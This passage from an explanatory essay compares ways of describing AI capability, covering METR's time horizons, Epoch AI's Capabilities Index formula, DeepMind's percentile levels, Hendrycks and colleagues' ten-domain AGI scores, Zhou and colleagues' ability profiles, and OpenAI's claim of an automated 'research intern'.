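METR's November update also included tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models were asked to design new tests of AI, METR's researchers considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are a good reason not to apply the software horizon to research as a whole.

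### One scale from many benchmarks

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index doesn't use human performance as its unit. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness s, and looks for the values that best fit all the known scores:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.1. A model at 150 should score 50%, one at 160 should score 73%, and one at 170 should score 88%. The method can compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models' results link the tests, much as chess ratings compare players who have never played each other. Epoch AI chose the units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

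In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points more than GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record soon afterwards. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year.

The index assumes that all models can be ranked in a single order, and that the order of difficulty of the benchmarks is roughly the same for every model. This is reasonable for models, because those that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. It would not be reasonable for a cat or a child, which the index does not cover. Nguyen and Fithian say the drawback is that the scores are harder to interpret. Most people have some idea what a four-hour task is, but a score of 174 means nothing until it is compared with another score.

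Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR report on Anthropic, which concluded that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. This comparison uses the index, so it holds only if a point gained in 2026 is as much progress as a point gained in 2024. The index's formula gives each point the same effect on the odds of success on a given benchmark, but it can't guarantee that points took equal effort to gain or are equally useful.

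### Percentiles of skilled adults

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris, Shane Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels based on how many people an AI outperforms. This scheme is more practical than Legg's earlier attempt, with Hutter, to give every possible agent a single score. An "Emerging" system is at least as good as an unskilled person. A "Competent" one reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

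Morris and colleagues also class each system as narrow or general. They rate the chess program Stockfish as superhuman but narrow, and the ChatGPT of 2023 as general but only Emerging. By skilled adults they mean people who have the relevant skill, so they compare an AI's English writing with that of fluent English writers rather than people in general.

For a single task, this is much better than "PhD-level", because anyone can ask which people took the test and how they scored. OpenAI's o3 was already a Virtuoso at contest programming in December 2024, when it outscored more than 99% of contestants. But the rating still depends on which people are chosen for comparison, as the disagreement over GPT-4's bar exam percentile showed.

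The general levels bring back the problem of weights, because a general system has to reach the required percentile on most cognitive tasks, and someone has to decide which tasks count. The spacing of the levels is also partly arbitrary. If ability follows a bell curve, the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles are fairly evenly spaced, at 0, 1.28 and 2.33 standard deviations above the average. But "Superhuman" has no upper limit, so a program that barely beats the world chess champion is at the same level as one that would win nearly every game.

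### Domains and profiles

In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed counting an AI as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of an adult with a good education. They took their list of abilities from a theory psychologists built by studying which mental tests the same people tend to do well on. The list has ten domains, worth ten points each.

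| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| *Total* | *27* | *57* |

The ten separate scores are far more informative than a school level. They show that GPT-5 matched an educated adult in reading, writing and school mathematics, and that neither model could store new long-term memories. A critic can dispute one score without rejecting the others. However, GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and later models solved famous open problems, so the mathematics scale stops too low to measure that progress.

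The total is much less useful. Giving every domain ten points is a choice, and hardly any points are for physical skill, so a robot as agile as a cat would gain almost none for its agility. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90 points but no long-term memory would be like a person with amnesia. GPT-5's 57 points also can't usefully be read as a little over half the way to AGI, because the missing points may be much harder to get than the ones it already had.

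In 2025, Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave each of 15 models a profile of 18 numbers instead of a total score. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, including several kinds of reasoning and knowledge. Each scale runs from 0 for no demand to 5 or more for extreme demand, with a written description of each level. An LLM rated about 16,000 benchmark questions on every scale. Each profile gives the level on each scale at which the model succeeded half the time.

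If a question about drug interactions needs level 4 knowledge of biology but only level 2 reasoning, a model whose profile shows level 3 knowledge of biology will probably fail, however well it reasons. The researchers could predict GPT-4o's success or failure on new questions with about 88% accuracy by comparing demands with profiles in this way. Users can learn from such a prediction whether the model is likely to manage a particular task.

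A profile can show that one model is ahead of another on twelve scales and behind on six, without ranking them overall. Each scale still assumes that questions with higher ratings are harder for every model. The scale descriptions also reflect people's ideas of what makes a question demanding, which may not apply to models. The step from level 1 to 2 may not be as big as the step from 4 to 5. Few people can remember 18 numbers, which is probably the main reason profiles haven't replaced comparisons to PhDs.

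### The research intern

OpenAI has described some of its goals as job titles. Bellan (2025), in *Sam Altman says openai will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, reported that the company expected an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated researcher in 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the intern goal. It defined a research intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

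Much of the evidence concerned how heavily OpenAI's researchers use AI agents. In mid-August the agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains, this measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends all night failing to fix a bug adds to the total.

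OpenAI's better evidence is that agents' success rate on the tasks researchers gave them rose between January and July. But people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning was still a tiny part of what the agents did.

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and graded the result, which is a good reason to want an outside test. But OpenAI probably has met the goal as it defined it. The definition allows human direction and requires only well-defined tasks, and independent results on physics calculations and AI experiments make it likely that the best models can do many such tasks.

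Companies take on interns for more than those tasks, though. A good intern learns a lot about the project over the summer and may become a colleague. OpenAI's definition requires neither, but the word "intern" suggests both, so the label can mislead most readers even when it fits the definition.

"Intern" also suggests a career in which the intern later becomes a researcher. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a year and a half after its target date for the intern. People often move from one job to the other in a few years, but an AI may need different abilities for the second job, such as choosing problems and judging which results matter. Models were weakest at these in METR's judgment tasks, and we can't tell from the job titles how long it will take them to improve enough to do the second job.

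### Something that fits in a headline

A replacement for everyday use has to be about as short as "PhD-level". Naming the task and the success rate is often enough. For example, "AI solves about half of week-long software tasks" is shorter than Faisal's headline and is limited to what METR measured.

Readers would still tend to assume that a system which can do that is also good at everything easier. Reporting a surprising failure next to the success would help. For example, an article about GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games could add that the model often guesses when it doesn't know a fact. The Microsoft experiment suggests that people can cope with a machine whose mistakes are unlike ours if they can see them.
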